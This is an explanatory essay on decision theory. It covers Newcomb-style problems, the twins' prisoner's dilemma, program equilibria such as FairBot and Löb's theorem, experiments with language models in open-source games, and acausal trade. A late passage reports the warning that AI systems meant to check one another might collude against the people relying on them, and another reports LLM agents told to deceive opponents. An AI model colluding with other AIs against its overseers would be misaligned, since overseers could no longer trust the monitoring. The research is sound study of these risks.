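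Agents would have had difficulty learning to take one box. Suppose the opaque box holds $10 when full, the other box always holds $1, and a perfect predictor knows that an agent takes one box 90% of the time. The opaque box is then full in 90% of rounds, whichever act the agent performs. The agent earns $9 on average when it takes one box and $10 when it takes both. If it learns by comparing these averages, it will take both boxes more often. The predictor will then fill the opaque box less often, and the agent will end up with $1 a round instead of the $10 it would earn by always taking one box. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others that agents which learn the values of acts can settle only on *ratifiable* policies, those that still look best to an agent already following them, which rules out always taking one box here.

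An agent that compares whole policies avoids this trap if it knows that the predictor responds to its policy. Aryal and colleagues built that knowledge into their agent, much as Yudkowsky and Soares add the arrow from Fiona's procedure to the forecast in their causal diagram by hand. Neither paper shows how an agent could learn that the predictor responds to its policy.

### Lifetimes, problems and Procreation

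Both studies count the results of everyone who meets the predictor, including those who find an empty box. Schwarz thinks this method answers an engineer's question of how to build an agent that will do well over its lifetime. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. By that measure, selfish followers of CDT generally do better, as they do among people who can already see the million. He admits he cannot prove his measure is the right one.

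Schwarz also doubts that FDT would always win by the engineer's measure, since an engineer would avoid it if someone was waiting to punish its followers. Bentham's Bulldog similarly imagines a government that tortures anyone who believes in FDT. As a commenter answered, one can invent such a world for any theory. Schwarz's more interesting example, Procreation, involves no such punishment.

A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather be miserable than never have existed. Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life 10 and a happy life without children 100. Suppose also that he would have had a 5% chance of existing if FDT had advised against having children. If he follows FDT, he values having children at about 10 and not having them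 at 0.05 × 100 = 5, so he has children. A follower of CDT with the same father takes his own existence for granted, has no children and is happy.

One of Schwarz's readers argued that the story is impossible, because the father would have had no reason to have children unless his own existence had depended on the same choice. Schwarz replied that the man only needs *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. Another reader complained that the two men face different problems, because staying childless would give a follower of CDT a good life but would probably mean that a follower of FDT never existed. Heighn, who defends FDT online, also considers the case unfair. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that people who follow CDT in this case are happy and people who follow FDT are not.

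The complaint about fairness has some force, because a follower of CDT whose father also followed CDT would probably never have been born. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the same kind of comparison for the copy of Fiona. But a man cannot choose a father who shares his decision theory, and among men who are actually in this position, followers of FDT have worse lives.

The example also raises a problem for measuring a decision theory's success by how well it spreads. A family that followed FDT could continue for generations with every member miserable, while a family that followed CDT would die out after one happy generation. This cannot happen in Topper's simulations, because agents who get more of what they want are always more likely to reproduce.

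### Judging acts, people and procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares use several different measures of success without distinguishing them. They most often seem to ask which theory would get a person the most utility over her lifetime if she used it to make decisions. He understands CDT and EDT as theories of which *acts* are right, so the success of a theory about which procedure to use would not show that either is wrong.

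MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure to use. The best procedure depends on the world a person lives in, and no human brain could constantly do the calculations that any of the three theories requires. He relies on rules of thumb instead, and says he is glad he doesn't run CDT either.

His alternative is to judge acts, characters, rules and procedures by the same standard, so that the right one of each kind is the one with the highest expected utility. If we calculate expected utility as CDT does, this standard agrees with Parfit's view that a selfish hitchhiker should become someone who will pay, but that paying is the wrong act.

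This explains how a follower of CDT can accept Topper's results about the transparent boxes without leaving $1,000 behind. It is less helpful to someone deciding what to do in the city. If she has become the right sort of person, she will pay, and MacAskill's theory implies both that she has the right character and that paying was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory whose verdicts don't conflict in this way.

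Demski's reply to MacAskill judges success more clearly, by expected utility according to the probabilities an agent held before she observed anything. A follower of UDT does best by this measure. MacAskill objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, would then have to choose avocado. Demski answers that her policy can depend on what she learns, so she should choose the hummus.

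Demski also thinks that anyone who describes a decision problem should say how people come to face it. We can then judge a theory by how its followers do in that whole process, including those who never reach the final choice. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that UDT does best, at least for a single agent who knows the relevant probabilities. But the claim then becomes almost true by definition, since UDT tells people to choose the policy that scores highest on this measure. Someone who thinks that only the possibilities still open when the agent chooses matter will reject both the measure and UDT.

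### Would Carl rebuild himself?

A more direct challenge to CDT uses its own standard. Suppose Carl is a computer program that can rewrite itself. If he expects predictors to examine him in future, rewriting himself as a one-boxer will cause them to fill his boxes. Under CDT, he should therefore stop using CDT, at least for those problems. This is the argument from precommitment again, but Carl can commit once for all future predictors instead of separately before each one.

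However, Carl would not turn himself into Fiona. Suppose that one predictor examines him on Monday, he rewrites himself on Tuesday, and another predictor examines him on Wednesday. Later he faces both pairs of boxes. Nothing he does on Tuesday can cause Monday's predictor to fill a box, so he makes sure that he will still take both of those boxes. He will take only one of Wednesday's. If both predictors are 99% accurate, and Monday's also foresees how he will rewrite himself, the expected payoffs are:

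| | Monday's predictor | Wednesday's predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl, if he does not rewrite himself | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Carl, if he rewrites himself | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Fiona | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The rewritten Carl treats two identical pairs of boxes differently depending on when someone examined him. Yudkowsky and Soares find this suspicious, but it makes sense to Carl because the date of the examination determines what his rewriting can cause.

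Fiona has no similar reason to change her decision procedure. If a blackmailer can predict well enough who will pay, Carl would spend money beforehand to become someone who refuses, while Fiona already refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would not want to switch to CDT even after receiving the threat, because a version of FDT that switched then would attract more blackmail.

The argument shows that CDT is not a stable design for an agent that can rewrite itself and expects to meet predictors. It does not show that two-boxing is irrational for someone whose boxes are already full or empty, since CDT gives the same advice about those boxes before and after Carl rewrites himself. Wanting to rewrite oneself is also not always a sign of a bad theory. If someone began fining agents for using FDT, Fiona would have good reason to rewrite herself. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is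 stable in fair problems, as far as they know.

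## The prisoner's dilemma between twins and between programs that read each other

In the problems so far, one person chooses and a predictor responds. If two people face the same choice and each can foresee what the other will do, each is both a chooser and a predictor. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Topper's simulated agents played. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried the game on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor invites each of two prisoners to confess. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Game theorists call staying silent *cooperating* and confessing *defecting*.

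### Twins in separate rooms

Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper on FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. A woman and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The table shows what the woman receives.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

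Carl, who follows CDT, defects because nothing he does affects his twin, and defecting gains him an extra $1,000 whatever his twin does. His twin reasons identically, so each leaves with $1,000. Fiona, who follows FDT, asks how the reasoning that she and her twin share should end. If it ends in cooperation, she gets $1,000,000, and if it ends in defection, she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. Eve, who follows EDT, also cooperates, because her own cooperation is strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

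Carl agrees that he and his twin will do the same thing, and he correctly expects both of them to defect. But he thinks that if he cooperated, his twin would still defect, leaving him with nothing. Fiona thinks he is wrong to hold his twin's choice fixed when he imagines reasoning differently, because that choice depends on the same reasoning.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), Steven Brams called the dilemma a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) went further and argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

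Lewis first retells the dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000. A prisoner who declines gets nothing for it, but the other prisoner receives a million dollars in an opaque box. So three things are true of each prisoner:

1. She can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his $1,000.

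The first two conditions also hold in Newcomb's problem, but the third is replaced by the condition that the chooser gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her $1,000. Lewis connects the two conditions by removing details that do not matter to her decision. The prediction need not come before her choice, as long as she cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided that the million depends on some process from which one *could* predict her choice. One such process is to put a replica of her in the same situation and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it need not be very reliable. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner. The third condition of the dilemma is therefore a special case of the condition in Newcomb's problem.

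Some philosophers resist the last step. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintains that only some prisoner's dilemmas are paired Newcomb problems. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the choosers know. For example, the chooser in Newcomb's problem is told that the predictor is reliable, whereas the prisoners are usually told nothing about how alike they are. Lewis anticipated this. He says that if a prisoner thinks the other's choice is no guide to her own, she should defect according to every theory, though one might still call her situation a version of Newcomb's problem. The dispute is then mostly about what to call such cases, and it does not affect twins, who know how alike they are.

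The equivalence does not favour cooperation. Lewis concluded that one-boxing and cooperating with a similar partner reflect the same opinion "in two guises", and he disagreed with it in both. He would defect even if he were certain that the other prisoner would choose as he did. To readers who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too strange to teach anyone about rationality, he replied that it is equivalent to the prisoner's dilemma, which is common.

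### How alike the players must be

Suppose that cooperating costs me c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c, and that each of us matches the other's choice with probability p. If I cooperate, I pay c and receive b with probability p. If I defect, I pay nothing and receive b only if we fail to match:

Cooperating: pb − c

Defecting: (1 − p)b

Cooperating is worth more when pb − c exceeds (1 − p)b, which is to say when

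(2p − 1)b > c

In Newcomb's problem and the twins' dilemma, c is the $1,000 left behind and b is the million. The condition becomes 2p − 1 > 0.001, or p > 0.5005, which is also the accuracy above which Eve takes one box. Lewis gives the same threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, or c/b. In ordinary favours, c is larger relative to b, so p must be higher.

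| Benefit to the other player, as a multiple of the cost | Matching probability above which cooperating is worth more |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5005 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | 0.9 |

Like the predictor's accuracy, p has to hold separately for people who cooperate and people who defect. In a population where everybody independently cooperates 90% of the time, two strangers make the same choice 82% of the time, yet one stranger's choice is no evidence about the other's. Let x be the probability that the other player cooperates if I cooperate, and y the probability that he cooperates if I defect. Then the condition becomes (x − y)b > c. Among these strangers, x and y are both 0.9, so I never do better by cooperating. Lewis avoids this problem by averaging the probability of a match if I cooperate and the probability of a match if I defect.

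Carl doesn't use the formula, because he holds the other player's choice fixed and sees only the cost. Eve uses whatever probabilities her evidence supports. Fiona counts only matches that result from a shared decision procedure. Suppose a proportion s of the people she might meet are twins, who share her procedure, and the others' choices don't depend on hers. She gains sb − c on average by cooperating, so she cooperates if s is greater than c/b. With Newcomb's figures, she cooperates if slightly more than one in a thousand of them are twins. If the benefit is only twice the cost, more than half must be twins. Fiona still has no precise test of who counts as a twin.

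The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments in which biological twins cooperated more often than strangers, but nothing suggests that the twins reasoned as Fiona does. They may have done so because they like each other more than strangers do.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that rational people need no special resemblance, because reason should lead them to the same answer. He tested this on twenty friends in a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). Each friend had to send him one choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one player cooperated, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would receive $57 in total if all cooperated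 and $19 if all defected.

Hofstadter compares the problem to dividing 507 by 13. A schoolgirl who finds that the answer is 39 can be sure that a careful schoolboy across the country will find the same, although neither influences the other. If the dilemma has a rational answer, that answer is the same for everybody, so the only possible results are that all twenty players cooperate or all twenty defect. Each player gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so each should cooperate, even if the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. Hofstadter calls people *superrational* if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

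Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Martin Gardner said that the problem was like Newcomb's paradox and defected with regret. Another friend lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Even the cooperators disappointed Hofstadter. One had tossed a coin, one did not want a scientific magazine to record him as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred being swindled to swindling someone else.

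The comparison with division leaves out the temptation to defect. The schoolgirl gains nothing by writing 49 once she knows that the answer is 39, but a player who has worked out that the other nineteen will cooperate can get $95 instead of $57 by defecting. Hofstadter answers that if this thought persuades one player, it will have persuaded the others too. Fiona gives Carl the same reply, and someone who rejects it in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to accept it here. Twenty players who all defected would also have given the same answer, so the fact that rational players answer alike does not by itself show which answer is rational.

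Even Fiona might have defected, given how his friends reasoned. Suppose that k of the other nineteen players are twins who share her decision procedure, and that 30% of the rest would cooperate and 70% would defect whatever she did. Cooperating earns her $2 more from each twin. It costs her $2 with each non-twin who cooperates and $1 with each who defects, or $1.30 on average. She gains only if 2k exceeds 1.3(19 − k), which requires at least eight twins. Superrationality is a special case in which all nineteen are twins and everybody knows it.

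Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game that shows how easily such confidence can weaken. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worth more than $100 on average only if each of the other nineteen, choosing independently, is at least 89% likely to hold back. Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should press, but Wolf would have pressed. Hofstadter conceded that a slight doubt can grow into what he called "reverberant doubt", because a person who notices her own hesitation will suspect that the others are hesitating too.

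People who reason alike can still act differently. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends a telegram, but pays nothing if more than one person sends one. Twenty superrational people would each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it landed on one particular number. The chance that exactly one of them sends a telegram is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. A player whose roll tells her not to send gains nothing by keeping quiet, so she has to stick to the policy after it has stopped being useful to her, much like someone who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box. Hofstadter says that anyone who would ignore the die never really decided to follow it.

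He ended the column with a real contest, the Luring Lottery. The magazine would offer a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the number of entries. Readers could enter as often as they liked by writing the number of entries they wanted on a single postcard. A larger number improved a reader's chance of winning but shrank the prize, and one postcard with "1,000,000" on it would reduce it to at most a dollar.

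Neal thinks defecting is right, because he classes the dilemma with his "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, where a person's choice is only a sign of what people like her tend to do. His verdict assumes that the players care only about their own payoffs, and he notes that this rules out most people's actual motives. The verdict is most convincing for strangers who loosely resemble each other, like Hofstadter's friends. Exact twins are a harder case for him, because the link between them is much closer than a shared tendency, though he could still say, as Lewis does, that neither twin affects the other.

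### Programs that compare code

It is hard to tell whether two people reason alike, but we can compare two computer programs line by line. Suppose each player submits a program to play for her. Each program receives the other's code as input, then cooperates or defects. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one while the other player's program stayed the same. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

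The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Several writers had described it before Tennenholtz, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call it CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If both players submit it in the twins' dilemma, both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1,000. So neither player has a reason to change programs, although both would defect if they chose acts directly.

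Tennenholtz proved the much more general result that program equilibria can produce any set of payoffs the players could achieve in the game, as long as it is *individually rational* for everyone. A payoff is individually rational for a player if it is at least as good as the worst result the others could force on her. The possible outcomes include mutual cooperation, but also mutual defection and many lopsided arrangements.

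CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if two communities write slightly different versions, the versions defect against each other. A different variable name is enough, even if the programs otherwise behave identically. Two people would hardly ever pass such a test. A more useful program has to respond to what the other program does, whatever its code looks like.

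### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. This system can express statements about programs and about its own proofs. If the system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when the other program also cooperates.

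The outcome is less clear when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. It looks consistent for both proofs to exist and both programs to cooperate, but also for neither proof to exist and both to defect. One might expect defection, since a proof would seem to need an endless series of steps in which each program proves that the other proves something about it.

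A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they cooperate. Write □C for "the system proves C". Löb's theorem is that

if the system proves □C → C, then it proves C.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □C → C only if it can also prove C. This is surprising because □C → C means only that C is true if the system can prove it, and anyone who trusts the system will believe this of every statement.

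Now let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate with each other.

1. Suppose that the system proves C.
2. It then also proves that the second FairBot cooperates, and the first FairBot will find a proof of this. In the same way, the second will find a proof that the first cooperates.
3. Each FairBot cooperates when it finds such a proof, so both cooperate, and C is true.
4. These steps use only the two programs' code and elementary facts about proofs, so the system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves □C → C.
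5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves C.

Since a proof of C exists, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The supposition in the first step is legitimate because it is used only to prove the conditional in the fourth. C then follows from that conditional by Löb's theorem, without the supposition.

The proof of the theorem is short. Suppose the system proves □C → C. We can use a method of Kurt Gödel's to construct a sentence L that the system proves is equivalent to "if the system proves L, then C".

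1. If the system proves L, it proves "if the system proves L, then C". It can also check its own proof of L, so it proves that it proves L. Putting these together, it proves C. Hence □L → □C.
2. We assumed □C → C, so □L → C.
3. But □L → C is equivalent to L, and the system can follow the reasoning so far, so it proves L.
4. Since the system proves L, it also proves □L. Together with □L → C, this gives a proof of C.

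A real program cannot search forever, so DupocBot, described by Duclaux and colleagues, checks only proofs up to a fixed length and defects if none shows that the other program will cooperate. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues used a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length to show that two copies of DupocBot still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Neither argument depends on the wording of the code, so programs can cooperate this way despite differences that would make CliqueBot defect.

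However, seemingly minor changes to the rule do matter. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default and cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when the two meet. Duclaux and colleagues answered this by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. The swap turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. No program can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other reported results in Lean, a language for verifying proofs.

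FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could safely defect against them. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several alternatives. One cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program is very likely to defect against a program that always defects. Another, called CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's cooperation.

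CIMCIC's question sounds like Fiona's, but its "if" is purely logical, so a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If the system could prove that CIMCIC defects, it could also prove that if CIMCIC cooperates, the other program cooperates, because the first part would be false. CIMCIC would find this second proof and cooperate, contradicting the first. A system that proves only true statements therefore never proves that CIMCIC defects. So in this one game, a program can reason about its own cooperation without a theory of impossible suppositions, though Fiona still lacks such a theory for the general case.

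Proof search may not work in practice if the other program is a large neural network because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what the network will do.

### Running the other program

A program can also predict its opponent's move by simulating it. If both programs always do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem, which Cooper and colleagues call the εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated program's move.

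Suppose that ε is 5% and two of these programs meet. The first probably simulates the second, which probably simulates the first in turn, but each run has a 5% chance of cooperating without simulating anything, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain continues past n runs is 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. It lasts 20 runs on average, and only about 0.6% of chains are longer than 100 runs. Once the last run cooperates, each earlier run copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, so both players' programs cooperate.

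A player who submits a program that always defects can exploit this only slightly. In the twins' dilemma, with ε at 5%, she would earn

0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

instead of $1,000,000. In general, always defecting against this program yields εb, and cooperating yields b − c, so two of these programs are in equilibrium as long as ε is below 1 − c/b. A program that cooperates some of the time does no better than the better of these two options, because the εGroundedFairBot will copy its defections too.

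The method breaks down with three players because each program would have to simulate two others, so every simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε at 5% that is 1.9, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, then runs the other programs on shortened versions of the sequence, so every simulation has fewer steps left than the one that started it. With shared random numbers, these programs can reach essentially every outcome in Tennenholtz's result. Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all of those outcomes without shared random numbers.

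### Seeing only how similar the other player is

Few agents can read each other's code in full, but many can tell roughly how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two players each submit a policy for a prisoner's dilemma, and each policy observes a single number that measures how different the two policies are.

In the paper's simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold. A player cooperates if the number they observe is no higher than their threshold, and otherwise defects. The number is the distance between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Cooperating raises the other player's payoff by 3 and lowers the cooperator's own by 1. If both thresholds are 1, the distance is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both players always cooperate.

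Suppose that one player lowers her threshold by a small amount d, so that she defects more often. The distance between the two policies is then also d. Her policy now cooperates only if the error is at most 1 − 2d, so it defects with probability 2d, which raises her expected payoff by 2d. The other player's threshold is still 1, but he observes a greater difference and defects with probability d, which lowers her expected payoff by 3d. She loses d overall, so she does better to keep her original threshold. The same calculation shows that this equilibrium holds only if cooperating gives the other player at least twice what the cooperator gives up. Policies that always defect are also in equilibrium.

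With a suitable measure of difference, this single number allows every individually rational outcome to occur in some equilibrium, as full access to code does. The paper also proves that if the game and the measure treat the players symmetrically, copies count as maximally similar, and some further assumptions hold, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Full access to code does not guarantee equal payoffs in such equilibria.

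The paper's experiments tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. They used a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs, two networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, and they generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random opponents. The two then reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of these runs, with an average payoff of about −2.77. So cooperation could survive some selfish adaptation, though it weakened, and the networks had to begin with a tendency to treat copies differently.

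### Language models and partly visible programs

Until recently, researchers in this field mostly analysed programs that people had written to illustrate a point. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

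They then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, inspect the opponent's code and rewrite their own. They told some agents to maximise their payoff honestly, some to deceive where it helped, and some simply to maximise it. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also report that populations of agents reached approximate program equilibria. But each program played ten rounds, and the agents rewrote their programs over ten further rounds, so ordinary reciprocity may account for some of the cooperation, as it could not in a single game between FairBots.

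*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code. This avoids having to prove things about complicated programs, but it loses FairBot's guarantee because a model can misinterpret a program.

Duclaux and colleagues weaken transparency in another way, by giving each program probabilities for what the opponent's program might be. One version of DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the candidates it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is high enough. An opponent can exploit it if the probabilities are misleading. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged when more successful programs spread. They present this partly as a warning, because AI systems that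 are supposed to check one another might cooperate against the people relying on them.

They also prove that transparency helps only if it reveals changes in behaviour. If either player could always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, every equilibrium in which each player picks a single program would have the outcome of an equilibrium of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Cooperation can be sustained when a player who submits a less cooperative program gets a less cooperative response.

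### What Carl would submit

Carl can respond to that incentive without changing his decision theory. The other program will read whatever he submits, so his choice of program causally affects what it does. In the twins' dilemma, submitting FairBot instead of a program that always defects gains him $999,000 if the other player has submitted FairBot. The choice makes no difference if the other player's program always defects, and FairBot costs him $1,000 if that program always cooperates. If these are the only three possibilities, Carl and Fiona would both calculate that they should submit FairBot as long as the other player's program is more than 1/999 as likely to be FairBot as to be one that always cooperates.

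In the exchange MIRI published, Soares offers the prisoner's dilemma as the clearest case in which FDT departs from standard game theory. Game theorists assume that the players know one another to be rational, which Soares thinks amounts to assuming that they know one another to follow CDT. If they knew instead that they all followed FDT, they would cooperate in a single game. Two FairBots also cooperate in a single game without promises or threats, but this gives Soares less support than it seems to, because neither FairBot weighs possible outputs of its own procedure. Each looks for a proof and follows a fixed rule. The people who submitted the FairBots were also playing a different game, in which cooperation is an ordinary equilibrium, so a game theorist can recommend FairBot to them and still tell twins in separate rooms to defect.

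*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* makes the same distinction. The players who choose the policies are in "an ordinary strategic situation", so the paper can study cooperation between similar agents without settling what an agent should do once it faces its copy. Carl and Fiona disagree only about that later choice. Suppose another program has already read Carl's decision procedure and made its move. Carl will defect, just as he takes both of Newcomb's boxes, and a program that read him accurately will have defected too. Fiona would cooperate in his position, and Carl would have rewritten himself to do the same if he had had enough warning.

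Program equilibria are therefore not evidence for FDT over CDT, but they do show that someone who designs an agent for others to read may have good causal reasons to make it cooperate with agents like itself. Those reasons disappear when the agents cannot read each other's code and nobody chose their decision procedures with the other in mind. Twins in that position can still cooperate, but only if each takes the fact that they think alike as a reason to cooperate.

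## Two distant agents who can only predict each other

Twins can cooperate without contact because they think alike. Two agents who think differently and want different things may still be able to cooperate if each can foresee what the other would do. In *acausal trade*, each agent does something the other values because it expects the other to do the same in return, and not otherwise. The agents never communicate, and each may have no direct evidence that the other exists.

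The idea grew out of arguments for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, such as Hofstadter's. In the transcript of his 2009 talk, Drescher adds that the person I help need not be the person who helps me. If my decision to help one stranger matches another stranger's decision to help me, I have a reason to help even if my benefactor never learns of it. Drescher leaves open whether this reasoning still works among people who are not perfectly rational.

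LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* drops the requirement that the agents be similar. This wiki article dates from 2012, and Joshua Fox wrote most of it, according to *Gems from the Wiki*. The article does not credit anyone with coining the name, which forum members were already using by July 2011.

Ngo's *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* (2024) uses "acausal trade" more broadly, as one of several names for any coordination between causally disconnected regions. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of answers to common objections, distinguishes acausal trade from cooperation based on similarity without prediction. Stuart Armstrong's *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019) distinguishes a copy of yourself in the next room, whom you will meet after you have both chosen, from a copy in another universe, whom you will never meet.

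### One exchange, step by step

In LessWrong's example, one agent mainly needs time and another mainly needs space, and each may find itself in a universe rich in what the other needs. An example with gardens and statues makes the arithmetic easier. Tara wants as many gardens as possible anywhere in the universe, and Samir wants as many statues as possible. In a day, Tara can make one garden or ten statues on her rocky land, while Samir can make one statue or ten gardens on his fertile land in a distant galaxy. Each has a day to spare, and they cannot send each other signals. If each makes what they want themselves, they produce one garden and one statue in total, but if each makes what the other wants, they produce ten of each.

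1. Tara has never heard of Samir, but from what she knows about planets and minds she concludes that someone like him probably exists.
2. She works out that he would value statues and could easily plant gardens.
3. She predicts what he would do if he foresaw that she would carve statues, and what he would do if he foresaw that she would not.
4. If she expects him to plant gardens only for someone who carves statues, she carves them. Otherwise she plants a garden of her own.
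5. Samir reasons in the same way about Tara.

If all goes well, Tara ends the day with ten statues she doesn't care about, and ten gardens exist that she will never see.

Tara's forecast of Samir has to include his forecast of her, which includes her forecast of him. If each simulated the other in full, neither would finish. Critch answers in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that they can instead write out arguments or proofs about each other, as two FairBots do. But FairBots can read each other's code, while Tara can only guess how Samir thinks.

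A suggestion on LessWrong is that she might only need to know that he is very good at achieving his goals, since the best strategy for one of them would also be best for the other. But this repeats Hofstadter's argument, which assumes that the two reason alike, and trade was not supposed to require that.

In Tara's place, Carl, who follows CDT, would plant his own garden, because nothing he carves can affect another galaxy. Eve, who follows EDT, would carve if her carving were good enough evidence that Samir was planting gardens. Fiona, who follows FDT, would carve if Samir's forecast depended closely enough on her decision procedure.

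### What has to be true

Let q be the probability that Samir exists and plants gardens if and only if he foresees that Tara will carve. Let R be the accuracy of his forecast, b the benefit to Tara if he plants and c the cost to her of carving. If she carves, he plants with probability qR, and if she doesn't, he plants with probability q(1 − R). Carving is therefore worthwhile when

q(2R − 1)b > c

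This is the condition for cooperating with a similar player, (2p − 1)b > c, with the benefit reduced for the chance that there is no such partner. Here b is ten gardens and c is one garden.

| Probability q of a suitable partner | Accuracy R above which carving is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.125 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 or less | No accuracy is enough |

The last row shows what happens when Tara has little reason to think that *a partner exists*. A comment on *Counterfactual trade* (2015) points out that people who are less confident of having a partner need a larger reward relative to what they give up. *Acausal trade: Introduction* (2017), also by Armstrong, includes this uncertainty in its simplest model, in which there are many closed rooms and each has only some probability of containing an agent.

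Under a proposal on LessWrong, an agent would divide its favours among possible partners according to how likely each is to exist. Tara would not improve her odds by dividing the day between a statue lover and a tapestry lover, but she would by pleasing many possible partners with the same statues. If there were twenty such partners, each with a 2% chance of both existing and planting ten gardens in return, she could expect up to four gardens for the one she gave up.

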